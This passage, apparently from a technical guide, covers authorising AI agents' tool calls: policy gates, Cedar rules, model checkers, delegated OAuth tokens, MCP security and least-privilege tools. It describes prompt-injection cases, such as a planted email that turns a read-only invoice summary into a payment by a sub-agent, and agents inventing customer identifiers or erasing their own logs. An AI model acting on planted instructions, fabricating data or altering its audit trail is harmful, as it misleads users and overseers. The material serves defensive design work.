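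Earlier refunds matter because several calls can each be acceptable and still add up to too much. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, while nothing tracks the total. A gate can prevent this by keeping a running total, but the policy must then specify whether failed calls count. *Agenra* (2026), a policy language for agents, counts a call against the limit as soon as the gate admits it, even if the tool then fails. Failed calls can therefore use up the allowance too early, but the agent can never exceed it.

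A gate can check only the calls that pass through it. If the agent can also run commands and find the payment service's key on the same computer, it can issue a refund without calling `issue_refund`. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) therefore requires that no tool can run without the gate's approval.

### What ScopeGate's tests show

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 prepared calls that ScopeGate should refuse, including altered account names, values of the wrong type and missing idempotency keys. The final version refused them all. In another test, a GLM-5.2 model spent 40 rounds trying to get a forbidden call through, and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 forbidden calls, none of which succeeded. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two legitimate ones. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate test with two models.

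The 48 prepared calls had exposed a serious mistake in an earlier prototype. Computers have a special value called NaN, short for "not a number", which represents the result of an impossible calculation. Any comparison that asks whether NaN is larger or smaller than something is false. A check written in the obvious way therefore lets it through:

```python
if amount > ceiling:
    refuse()
```

NaN is not greater than the ceiling, so the code doesn't refuse. The corrected version demands proof that the amount is acceptable:

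```python
if not (isfinite(amount) and 0 <= amount <= ceiling):
    refuse()
```

This is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults applied to one line of code.

The bug also shows the limits of such a small set of tests. ScopeGate always makes the same decision on the same call, so the 48 refusals show only how it handles those 48 calls. The prototype could have had a perfect score if the tests had not included NaN. The ten legitimate calls are even weaker evidence, because a gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time. There is good reason to trust ScopeGate's basic design, but it comes more from reading the short algorithm than from the test scores.

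### Facts from outside the model's reach

ScopeGate's second check works because the model can change the card in the call but not the list of permitted cards. If the model could add to the list, for instance by recording a card as "verified" after a chat with the customer, planted text could corrupt both the call and the list. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed during a conversation.

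The same applies to facts that a rule looks up. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an airline agent with a simulated customer who lied about a booking to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbade. Agents without a gate handled this correctly in at most one of 16 attempts. With a gate that read the booking from the database, they did so in all 16. Explaining the rule better in the prompt would probably not have helped, because the agent had the wrong facts.

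A database can also be wrong. *Agenra* gives the example of a compromised address book that supplies a false address, which the gate correctly accepts under its rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a similar risk in a rule that lets a bank's agent pay anyone in the customer's transaction history. An attacker could get into that history by sending the customer a small payment. A safer rule would allow payments only to people the customer has paid before. For each fact a rule relies on, the developer has to consider who can change the record it comes from.

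### A refund rule in Cedar

If every tool contains its own checks, a company may struggle to find out what its agents are allowed to do. The company can instead write the rules separately from the tools in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore, its service for running agents, where a gateway checks each tool call against the rules before passing it on. This policy feature became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

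AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a rule that lets only a user called John issue refunds. With a placeholder for the gateway's address, and the action name in the form that AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* requires, it reads:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway address>"
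)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The first three lines inside the brackets specify the kind of user, the tool and the gateway. The conditions after `when` use the username from the user's verified token, which the model can't alter, and the amount from the model's call. The gateway refuses any call that no `permit` rule matches. A company can also write `forbid` rules, which override every `permit`.

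Even this short rule has flaws. AWS describes the limit as "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. It also sets no lower limit, so a negative amount would pass unless the tool rejects it. And it doesn't check whose order the refund is for, so the tool still has to check ownership.

Software can find some kinds of mistakes in Cedar rules. The language has no loops and its rules can't change data, so a program can translate them into logical formulas and test every possible request at once. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows a rule that requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at the same time, so it never allows anything. Another allows orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. The analysis can also compare two versions of a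 policy and report whether the new one allows more. It would not detect the $500 mistake without a statement of the intended limit, because "less than 500" is a valid rule.

The AgentCore gateway also hides any tool that the rules never allow, so the model has fewer tools to choose from. The gateway still checks each call to the remaining tools.

Ordinary Cedar rules are applied to one call at a time, so they can't stop a series of small orders that together exceed a limit. AWS has added temporal policies, which apply to the sequence of calls in a session. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, these work only if each request includes a token identifying the session, and if the gateway and its tools are in the same AWS account and region. A company with tools in several accounts would need another way to track the total.

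### A second model as the checker

A developer can give the written policy to a model and have it approve or reject each call, instead of writing rules in code. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this on tau-bench's airline and shop tasks with two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model planned the work, wrote the calls and, under separate instructions, checked its own calls. When a call was rejected, the agent could revise it. After three rejections in a row, the last version went ahead anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of conversations.

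In the shop, GPT-OSS-20B's checker caught 94% of the calls it should have rejected, by the researchers' count. This changed the outcome little, as the table shows. A task counts as safely completed if the agent finished it without breaking the rules on identity, customer consent or made-up data.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed, with checker | Safely completed, no checker | Safely completed, with checker |
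|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The setup with planning and checking used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the plain agent, which is the "tax" in the title.

Sah and colleagues mainly blame the agents, which seldom found an acceptable way to continue after a rejection. That explains why so many tasks failed, but not why nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's completed tasks contained a violation. The checker seems to have missed many of them. The most common violation in the shop was a made-up identifier. In one conversation without a checker, a customer hesitated to give personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the zip code 12345 instead. Sah and colleagues propose a check in code that rejects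 any identifier not found in an earlier tool result, but did not test it.

The results provide little evidence about stronger models, and there is evidence that a better checker can match fixed rules. Yu and colleagues compared their policy gate with a model that read the whole conversation before every change to an airline's database. They found no significant difference in how many tasks the agent completed. However, conversations took 74% longer with the model, which made 347 decisions over 250 conversations. The gate took a few millionths of a second per decision. With a weaker model as the checker, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of tasks, compared with 32% under the gate.

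Models are least reliable as checkers when a value is almost right. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, tested requests to unlock a front door, which was allowed only if several conditions were met, including a sensor reading less than 30 seconds old. Across six setups of open models, a dedicated checker approved 18% of the unauthorised requests and, in the worst case, blocked 40% of the authorised ones. The errors were concentrated in near misses, such as a name capitalised differently or a reading one or two seconds too old. A check in code on the same system refused all 682 unauthorised requests that the researchers generated and allowed all 150 authorised ones.

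Stronger models make this kind of mistake too. Yu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to review calls that their own rule checker had already judged. In 30 of the 77 cases where the two disagreed, Claude was wrong about a fact that could be settled by reading the transcript. Four times it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window.

Some rules need a model's judgement, because code can't easily decide whether a customer's photograph shows a broken lamp. In *MetaPermit* (2026), a model answers a fixed set of questions about each call, such as whether the user's request justifies the recipient, and fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. Planted text then has to produce a combination of wrong answers instead of a single "allow". A simpler approach is to let the model add refusals but never override one from the code, so the $200 ceiling still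 holds if someone deceives the model. AgentCore can combine checks in a similar way. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes filters for prompt injection and sensitive data that run in addition to the Cedar rules.

### The cost of writing rules

Even a few rules can make a policy gate useful, which partly answers the objection that somebody has to write and maintain them all. Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks for the airline tasks of tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, and the share of tasks that gpt-4o-mini completed rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Success rose because the checks refused forbidden actions, such as cancellations, that the airline's tools would have carried out without any error. Such a cancellation left the database wrong and the task failed, whereas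 after a refusal the agent could try something else.

Nearly all of the gain came from the check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it refused a call. The check on baggage was right in only 2 of its 42 refusals, and most of them blocked a change that the task required. A team that looked only at the overall success rate might have kept the baggage check.

Models can also draft the rules. NOMOS, a system by Yu and colleagues, uses one to turn a written company policy into rules and then checks them with ordinary code. It produced ten rules from tau²-bench's airline policy. The share of the agent's booking changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, measured with a separate set of hand-written rules. The agent completed at least as many tasks with the drafted rules as with a full hand-written set.

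The drafts had to be checked. The model turned the instruction to authenticate each customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that did the authenticating. When Yu and colleagues turned the checks off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 shop rules could not work. Another draft, for a telephone company, prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company needs to send them. That rule was technically sound, and the researchers found the fault only when they applied it to old conversations and it refused 47 of 49 payment requests in the successful ones.

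Mellafe Zuvic's requirement would exclude rules drafted by a model, which seems stricter than necessary. The danger is that an attacker's text could shape the rules, but a model that drafts them from the company's own policy, before any customer has written anything, hasn't read such text. Zhan and colleagues rely on the same separation. They let models draft rules when the owner installs the software, and require the owner's approval for any later change that would loosen them. A person should still read the drafts, since a model can misunderstand a policy that contains no malicious text.

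### When rules block legitimate work

The other objection is that a gate will block things users are entitled to do. Yu and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, with rules that mostly limited the agent to recipients, channels and files the user had named. For banking, the rules also allowed payees from the transaction history. Without any attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 75% to 70% for travel bookings, from 79% to 71% for banking, from 88% to 65% for office work, and from 90% to 14% for Slack messaging.

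The differences come from how people use each service. A bank customer who wants to pay a friend usually names the friend. A Slack user might ask the agent to summarise an article a colleague posted, so the agent has to open a link the user never typed. The rule can't distinguish that link from one an attacker planted. In banking, it blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

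In 8 of 288 attacks, the banking rules also allowed the agent to respond to a planted instruction by paying someone already in the transaction history. A stricter rule would tie each payment to a request for that payment, but it would probably also refuse more legitimate payments.

The objection is therefore strong for an agent whose job is to act on whatever it reads, and much weaker for refunds, where the shop already knows the order, the price and the card. A developer can begin by checking the actions that are hardest to undo against a policy, and leave harmless lookups to the ownership checks. *Before the Tool Call* also lets the policy check pass a call to a person instead of allowing or refusing it. A shop could do this with refunds above $200 rather than refuse them.

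Rules also need a trial before they take effect. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends running them in a mode that records each decision without enforcing it. If the log shows that a rule would have refused hundreds of ordinary refunds, the developer can correct it before it affects customers. The log is less helpful for finding missing rules, because a call that breaks the policy but no rule looks the same as a legitimate one. In the shop tasks, Yu and colleagues found 21 violations of two policy clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules, including refunds to the wrong card.

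## Passing the user's authority to other services and agents

A policy gate can use the customer's identity because it runs in the application where the customer logged in. An outside service has no access to that session. Suppose Maya asks her company's assistant what meetings she has on Thursday, and the assistant's calendar tool sends a request to a separate calendar service. If the tool uses the assistant's service account, the calendar service can't identify who asked, just as the shop's order database couldn't.

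The runtime can take Maya's user ID from trusted context and add it to the request, but the service has to trust that ID without verifying it. It will return whichever calendar the request specifies, so a bug in the assistant could expose every employee's meetings.

Surapani and colleagues describe this arrangement in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform from AWS. Each agent runs under a service role with permissions for particular operations. AWS checks every call against that role, but the role doesn't identify the person the agent is working for. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's and Microsoft's platforms.

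### Three kinds of credential

The calendar tool could send the service account's credential, Maya's own token, or a delegated token, which lets the assistant act for her within stated limits.

| Credential | User the service can identify | Agent the service can identify | What the credential can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | None | The assistant | Usually every user's calendar |
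| Maya's own token | Maya | None | Whatever Maya's token allows |
| Delegated token | Maya | The assistant | Stated operations at one service, until it expires |

A service account is adequate for data that belongs to no particular user, such as a list of public holidays. For personal data, Maya's own token is better, because the calendar service can apply her permissions. But the token may also allow the assistant to delete meetings when she only wanted to list them. If other services accept the same token, anyone who obtains it from the calendar service can use it on those services too.

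*RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), an internet standard for exchanging tokens, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the service can't tell the assistant from Maya, even if the token has a narrow scope and a short life. Under delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for her. The difference matters when somebody has to find out whether Maya or the assistant deleted a meeting.

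### One calendar request, field by field

RFC 8693 extends OAuth, the usual standard for letting one application use a person's data in another without receiving the password. In OAuth, an authorisation server issues the tokens. When Maya asks about Thursday, the runtime sends that server an exchange request with these main fields:

| Field | Value in this request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | Maya's token from her login | Identifies the person for whom the assistant is acting |
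| `actor_token` | The assistant's own token | Identifies who will use the new token |
| `audience` | The calendar service | Specifies where the new token should work |
| `scope` | `calendar.read` | Specifies what the new token should permit |

The model doesn't need to see any of these tokens. The runtime should also authenticate itself to the authorisation server, because otherwise anyone who stole Maya's token could exchange it for others.

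The authorisation server validates both tokens and decides whether the assistant may act for Maya. Her token can help by listing permitted agents in a field called `may_act`. If the server agrees, it issues a new token. RFC 8693 doesn't prescribe the format, but a common choice is a JSON Web Token, a set of named values that the server signs:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://calendar.example.com",
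  "exp": 1796119500,
  "sub": "maya@example.com",
  "scope": "calendar.read",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant.example.com" }
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token, `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, `sub` is the user and `act` is the agent. The calendar service then makes six checks:

1. The signature is valid and comes from an authorisation server it trusts.
2. The audience is this calendar service.
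3. The token has not expired.
4. The scope covers reading a calendar.
5. The service allows this agent to act for users.
6. Maya may read the particular calendar in the request.

The sixth is an ownership check, which identifies the user from the token instead of a session. If the model mistakenly sends a request for Ben's calendar, the request passes the first five checks but fails the sixth, unless Ben has shared his calendar with Maya.

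Two details of the standard can undermine this. The actor token is optional, and without it the exchange can produce only an impersonation token. A request may also list several services and several scopes, and Jones and colleagues treat this as a request for every scope at every service. If a runtime uses one exchange to request permission to read the calendar and send email, it could therefore receive a token that can also read email. The runtime can avoid this by using a separate exchange for each service.

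### Tokens, consent and state in MCP

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP client in the agent's program sends tool calls to an MCP server, which may then call another service. MCP's *Security Best Practices* for the 28 July 2026 revision describes several ways such a server can use one party's authority on behalf of another.

An MCP server may accept a token issued for a different service and forward it to another, such as a calendar service. The calendar service may trust the request because it relies on the MCP server to check the token, when neither has checked it. Its logs may also attribute the request to the wrong program. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires an MCP server to reject any token that was not meant for it, and prohibits it from forwarding a client's token. To call the calendar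 service, the server needs a separate token from that service's authorisation server. MCP clients must specify which server a token is for when they request it, but this restricts the token only if the authorisation server supports the feature.

A user's consent can also benefit the wrong program. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many client programs to one outside service using a single client ID. When Maya approves the connection for her assistant, the outside service stores a cookie recording that she has approved this ID. If an attacker's program later asks to connect through the same proxy, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent page, because every program behind the proxy shares the same ID.

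To prevent this, the proxy must keep its own record of which programs each user has approved, and ask for the user's approval before sending them to the outside service. Its consent page must show the program's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the tokens. The July revision deprecates the automatic registration that made it easy for unknown programs to register with a proxy, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

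More consent pages also mean more interruptions. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) reports that repeated consent prompts are one of the MCP community's main complaints. An extension that became stable in June 2026 lets a company decide through its own login system which MCP servers employees can use, so Maya logs in only once. Her company's approval gives her access to a server, but it doesn't record what she has asked the agent to do there.

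The July revision also changed how servers keep track of earlier calls. Previous revisions used session IDs, which a badly written server could accept as proof of identity. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed removing them, partly because clients had always differed in what they treated as a session. A server that needs to keep a shopping cart between calls now issues a reference to it, called a state handle, and the model sends this back as an ordinary tool argument. Because the model writes the handle, it can be wrong for the same reasons as an order number.

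The Model Context Protocol guidance prohibits servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. It recommends storing each cart under both the handle and the user ID from the verified token, so that Ben's agent can't use Maya's handle to access her cart.

These rules help only where developers have adopted them. Dhamsania's *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (2026) warns that older servers may not have kept up. A study from May 2026, before the current revision, examined 7,973 live MCP servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without authentication. Some of those may have offered only public data, but all 119 OAuth servers the researchers tested had at least one authentication flaw. Brennenstuhl's *Agent authorization, on the record* tracks 39 public servers against 23 requirements for the July revision. By 3 November the project had observations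 for 611 of the 897 combinations, so it can't yet show how widely servers comply.

### A read-only task that becomes a payment

The MCP rules cover the connection between a client and a server, but they don't limit what one agent can pass to another. Surapani and colleagues give an example in which the failure occurs between agents.

1. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One of the emails contains text that requests a payment.
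3. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent, a second agent that it uses for part of the work, but doesn't pass on the limit that the task is read-only.
4. The sub-agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential.
5. The payment service authenticates the caller and makes the payment. Nothing in the request shows that the user wanted only a summary.

Gallo gives a rule that would prevent this. Let C₀ be the set of privileges the user grants for the task, and let Cᵢ be the set available at step i. Each step may keep or drop privileges but never add any:

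Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ, and therefore Cₙ ⊆ C₀.

For the summary, C₀ contains only (read, invoices in the inbox). A payment isn't in C₀, so it can't be in the sub-agent's set. In practice, the first agent would exchange its token for one the sub-agent can use, and the authorisation server would grant at most permission to read those invoices. The payment service would then refuse the token, even if neither model detected that the email was an attack.

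RFC 8693 makes such an exchange possible but doesn't require the new token to be narrower. The new token can record the sub-agent in `act` and the first agent in a second `act` nested inside it. Services must ignore earlier agents when they decide whether to allow a request, so the authorisation server's own policy has to limit what the new token allows. With macaroons and Biscuit tokens, any holder can add a limit to the token itself before passing it on, and later holders can't remove it.

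Narrowing a token doesn't restrict a sub-agent that can use a different one. A finance agent probably holds payment credentials because its job is to make payments. It might also still have a token from a manager's request that morning and use it for the payment in the email. Binding each token to its holder, a common defence against theft, doesn't help because the sub-agent is the rightful holder of both tokens.

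Gallo would require proof that each step continues the request that caused it, but leaves the cryptographic method to other work. A simpler precaution is to start the sub-agent separately for each task and give it only that task's token. The payment service must also refuse the sub-agent's general service account, because otherwise the sub-agent could still use that account.

The rule is also weaker when services describe permissions differently. Permission to "read invoices" in one system may correspond only to a broad "finance user" role in another. Gallo's guarantee then depends on how permissions are translated between the two, and a translation that is too broad gives the sub-agent extra authority without formally breaking the rule.

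### A broker for hijacked agents

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested whether shrinking authority can contain an agent whose model an attacker fully controls. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that seeks extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent.

They first tested a simple runtime of their own, which gave the first agent one broad token, passed it unchanged to sub-agents and tools, and let the model decide what was allowed. All four attacks succeeded, which was almost inevitable because the attacker controlled the model and nothing else could block an action.

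Dantuluri and Sundi examined how closely real software resembles that runtime. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and analysed MCP's July specification. By default, the three frameworks met none of eight requirements, which included narrowing authority at each step and checking calls outside the model. This agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's findings on LangGraph. MCP met some of the requirements, mainly because its tokens are short-lived and work only with their intended server, but it had no way to narrow authority between agents.

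The researchers then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new, short-lived token with narrower permissions that works only for the receiving agent, and checks it on every call. The broker blocked all four threats and 11 attacks on its own design, and it rejected 200,000 random or altered tokens.

Dantuluri and Sundi also measured what a compromised sub-agent could do in 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions. It could perform all 8,100 with the broad token and an average of 1.5 with the broker. They acknowledge that these numbers reflect the size of the tasks and of the simulated environment. More importantly, adding tools to the environment wouldn't increase what the sub-agent could do through the broker.

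The 200,000 rejected tokens are weak evidence, because random changes would almost never produce a valid signature. The broker can't stop misuse within a grant. If a sub-agent has permission to pay any supplier, an attacker can make it pay the wrong one. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also impersonate the agent it belonged to, so protection against theft depends on how well the system authenticates agents.

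Each check took about 2.6 microseconds and each exchange about 5.4. These times can't include a network request, which a separate authorisation server would need. The tests didn't use a live model, and the researchers have not released the code. They work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. Their design has a sound basis in older work on capabilities, but the tests don't show how well a company could define narrow grants for real tasks.

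### Jobs that run after the user has left

Suppose Maya asks the assistant to send her a summary of her meetings every Monday at seven. By the time the job runs, her session has ended and her access token has expired. The job could run with the service account, but the calendar service would again be unable to identify the user.

A better option is OAuth's refresh token, which an application can store and later exchange for new access tokens. Jones and colleagues allow an authorisation server to issue one when an application must work while the user is away. The July revision of MCP explains how clients can request refresh tokens, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP.

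While Maya is logged in, the application can save a job record with her user ID, the agent, the permitted scope and an end date. Each Monday, the runtime reads that record and obtains a short-lived token for the calendar. The model should not have access to the refresh token or be able to change the user in the record. If Maya has left the company or lost access to the calendar, the authorisation server or the calendar service should reject the request, and the job should stop.

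A job may also need more access than Maya approved. MCP handles this with step-up authorisation, in which a server rejects a call for insufficient scope and the client requests a token with broader scope. If nobody is there to approve the request, the job should wait. Clients are supposed to keep the scopes they already had, so a long task that steps up several times can finish with much more access than its last step needs.

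### Withdrawing permission during a task

Maya may also withdraw her permission while an agent is working. Suppose the authorisation server issues a calendar token at 10:00 that expires at 10:05, and she withdraws her permission at 10:01. Under RFC 8693, a token exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Revoking Maya's original token therefore doesn't automatically cancel the calendar token, which may keep working for four more minutes.

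Short lifetimes limit this delay. One example token in RFC 8693 lasts a minute, while others last an hour. For actions such as payments, the service can instead check with the authorisation server on each call that the token is still valid. Revocation then takes effect almost immediately, but each call needs an extra network request, and the service stops working when the authorisation server is down. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker checks for revocation on every call and rejects tokens derived from a revoked one.

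A token's expiry time doesn't show whether the task is still under way. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that is booking a flight when the user cancels. The token may be valid for another half hour, but the agent should no longer be able to pay. They found no standard mechanism for ending authority when the task ends. An application can do this on its own systems by marking the task as cancelled and having its policy gate check that status before every call. It also has to cancel requests already waiting with sub-agents, and it can't recall a payment that has gone through.

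### Recording the user, the agent and the grant

After a disputed action, an investigator needs to know who asked for it, which agent carried it out and what permission the agent had. A log entry for Maya's request might contain:

```
time:      2026-12-01 10:01:12 UTC
user:      maya@example.com
agent:     assistant.example.com
grant:     g-481, calendar.read, expires 10:05
call:      list_events("2026-12-03")
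decision:  allowed, own calendar
```

The grant number identifies the record of what Maya approved. If a sub-agent made the call, the entry should also list the agents before it, in order. The runtime should fill in these fields from verified tokens, not from the model's output.

Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

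An agent that can edit its own log could erase the evidence of a mistake or an attack, so the log needs to be somewhere the agent can't write freely. Each entry can include a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the previous entry so that later changes can be detected. The log shouldn't contain tokens, since anyone who reads them could use them, and it should omit personal details that an investigation wouldn't need.

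A complete record can show that Maya approved access to her calendar and that the assistant used it. It can't prove that she wanted a particular result, because the model chose the steps in between.

### Standards work in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has approved the basic standards: token exchange, a method for tying tokens to a particular service, and a structured format for requesting detailed permissions. OAuth 2.1, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) requires authorisation servers to implement, was still a draft on 16 August 2026, when Surapani and colleagues last checked. The working group aimed to submit it for approval in December.

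Work specific to agents was at an earlier stage. AIMS, a draft on agent authentication and authorisation, covers identity, delegation and audit, but no IETF working group had adopted it by that date. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), another individual draft, due to expire on 1 November, addresses the inconsistent ways current tokens represent an agent acting for a user. Without a common form, a calendar service may be unable to interpret the `act` field in a token from another company.

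OpenID Connect, the OpenID Foundation's established standard, lets an application verify who has logged in. It can therefore supply the identity at the start of a delegation, but it doesn't determine what an agent may do for that person. A concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre in the United States identifies gaps in authentication, audit and governance for agents and calls for logs that agents can't alter, but it is not a standard. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for large organisations among the maintainers' priorities for coming MCP releases.

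The hardest cases involve agents from different organisations, which may not share a login system, permission vocabulary or logs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that some of the resulting failures are beyond the control of any single organisation. A company can't verify how a partner's agents divide authority among themselves, but it can issue the partner a narrow, short-lived token and enforce the token's limits whenever the partner's agents call its own services.

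## Limiting what the agent's tools can do

A delegated token protects Maya's calendar only as well as its limits allow, and the developer has to choose limits for every tool. These determine whether the agent gets the tool at all, whether it can change data or only read it, and whose records it can reach. They also cover which fields the tool returns, how much the agent can spend, how many calls it can make and for how long.

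An agent's tools still need limits even when its software is isolated. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) ran an agent in a separate compartment under seL4, an operating-system kernel designed for security, and tested it on 249 attacks from AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks. When the agent could still call every function, 48% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 52% without the compartment.

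### Replacing a general tool

Developers sometimes give an agent one flexible tool, such as `run_sql(query)`, which runs any database command the model writes. If the tool uses a service account with full access, one wrong call can read or delete anything in the database. ServiceNow's ready-made agent, which could create records in any table, was nearly as broad. The table shows how a shop could narrow the tool in stages, with each stage keeping the earlier changes.

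| Change | What a wrong call can no longer do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Use a read-only credential | Change or delete data | Read every table |
| Replace `run_sql` with `get_order(order_id)` | Read staff accounts, or fetch thousands of orders at once | Read any customer's order |
| Filter by the session's customer | Read another customer's order | Return every field of the customer's own orders |
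| Return only three fields | Reveal staff notes, addresses or card details | Show the wrong one of the customer's orders |

The finished tool runs one fixed query, and the model supplies only the order number:

```sql
SELECT item, price, delivery_status
FROM orders
WHERE id = :order_id
  AND customer_id = :session_customer;
```

A refund tool can be just as narrow. If it accepts only an order number, the shop's code can look up the price and the original card, so the model can't enter 800 instead of 80 or supply a card number from an email. A check like ScopeGate's is still useful for partial refunds, where the model has to propose an amount.

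Surapani and colleagues distinguish several levels at which a developer can apply least privilege: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, what arguments the tool receives, what data it returns and what authority passes to sub-agents. Removing a tool addresses only the first level.

OWASP gives similar advice under "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of risks for LLM applications. It attributes this risk to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. For example, an agent that only summarises email should not have a tool that can also send it. OWASP recommends avoiding open-ended tools such as one that runs any shell command, using the current user's permissions instead of a shared privileged account, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends limiting how often an agent can act, to reduce the damage done before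 somebody notices a problem.

### Fields the agent doesn't need

Agents often read and pass on more than a task requires, even when nobody attacks them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea. The institutes gave three agents 12 routine tasks, including customer support and staff onboarding. No agent completed every task both correctly and safely, and successful runs often involved reading unnecessary data or sending information to the wrong people. The institutes deliberately had the tools return everything the real services would, so the agents had to decide what to leave out.

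Conversation with a user can make customer records harder to protect. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on tasks that included protecting records containing passport numbers, dates of birth and similar details. Attacks on those records succeeded in 5.6% of runs without an active user and 24.9% with a simulated one. The two versions differed in several ways, so the user's presence may not explain the whole increase.

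An agent can't reveal a passport number that its tool never returned. If the agent has to confirm a detail, the tool can accept the customer's answer and return only whether it matches, as the street check did in tau-bench.

### What one wrong call can cost

This example uses an invented shop with 200,000 customers, who have placed an average of four orders each. Refunds are still possible on 30,000 orders, with an average price of $60 and a maximum of $2,500. The payment service accepts five refunds a second.

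One version of the shop's agent has a key with full access. The other gets a key for customer 17, who has three orders. That key permits one refund of up to $80 and expires after ten minutes.

| Possible damage | Full-access key | Limited key |
|---|---|---|
| Customers whose data one call can expose | 200,000 | 1 |
| Orders one call can expose | 800,000 | 3 |
| Largest refund in one call | $2,500 | $80 |
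| Refunds if the agent repeats the mistake for 10 minutes | about $180,000 | $80 |
| Refunds if it continues for 100 minutes | $1.8 million | $80 |

In ten minutes the agent can refund 3,000 orders averaging $60, and in 100 minutes it can refund all 30,000. With a budget of b calls and a ceiling of m dollars per call, the total can never exceed

b × m,

which for the limited key is 1 × $80. Speed no longer matters, and nor does the reason for the mistake.

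Each limit prevents a different loss. Without the customer limit, an agent that read five orders a second could collect 3,000 other customers' orders before the key expired. Without the limit of one refund, it could refund all three of customer 17's orders, for up to $240. Without the expiry time, a thief could use the key to track customer 17's purchases for years, but not to get a second refund. Even with every limit, the agent can refund a lamp that the customer never returned.

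The limits hold only if the server enforces them and keeps the full-access key where the agent can't read it.

### How long a permission should last

A ten-minute limit is a compromise, because a customer who goes to look for a receipt may return to find that the key has expired, but a key that lasts all day can be misused long after the refund. The runtime can avoid this problem by issuing the key when the agent requests the refund instead of when the conversation starts. The banking policy in *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) limits permission to send money to one call within 30 seconds.

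*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes whether each call was permitted from whether the agent still holds authority after it has finished using it. If the shop's key lasts ten minutes and the refund takes two seconds, the key remains valid for nine minutes and 58 seconds longer than necessary. The server can cancel the key as soon as the payment service confirms the refund.

If the connection fails after the payment service receives a refund request, the runtime can't determine whether the refund went through. It should repeat the request with the same single-use idempotency key, because issuing a new permission could produce a second refund.

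### Two credentials that reached too far

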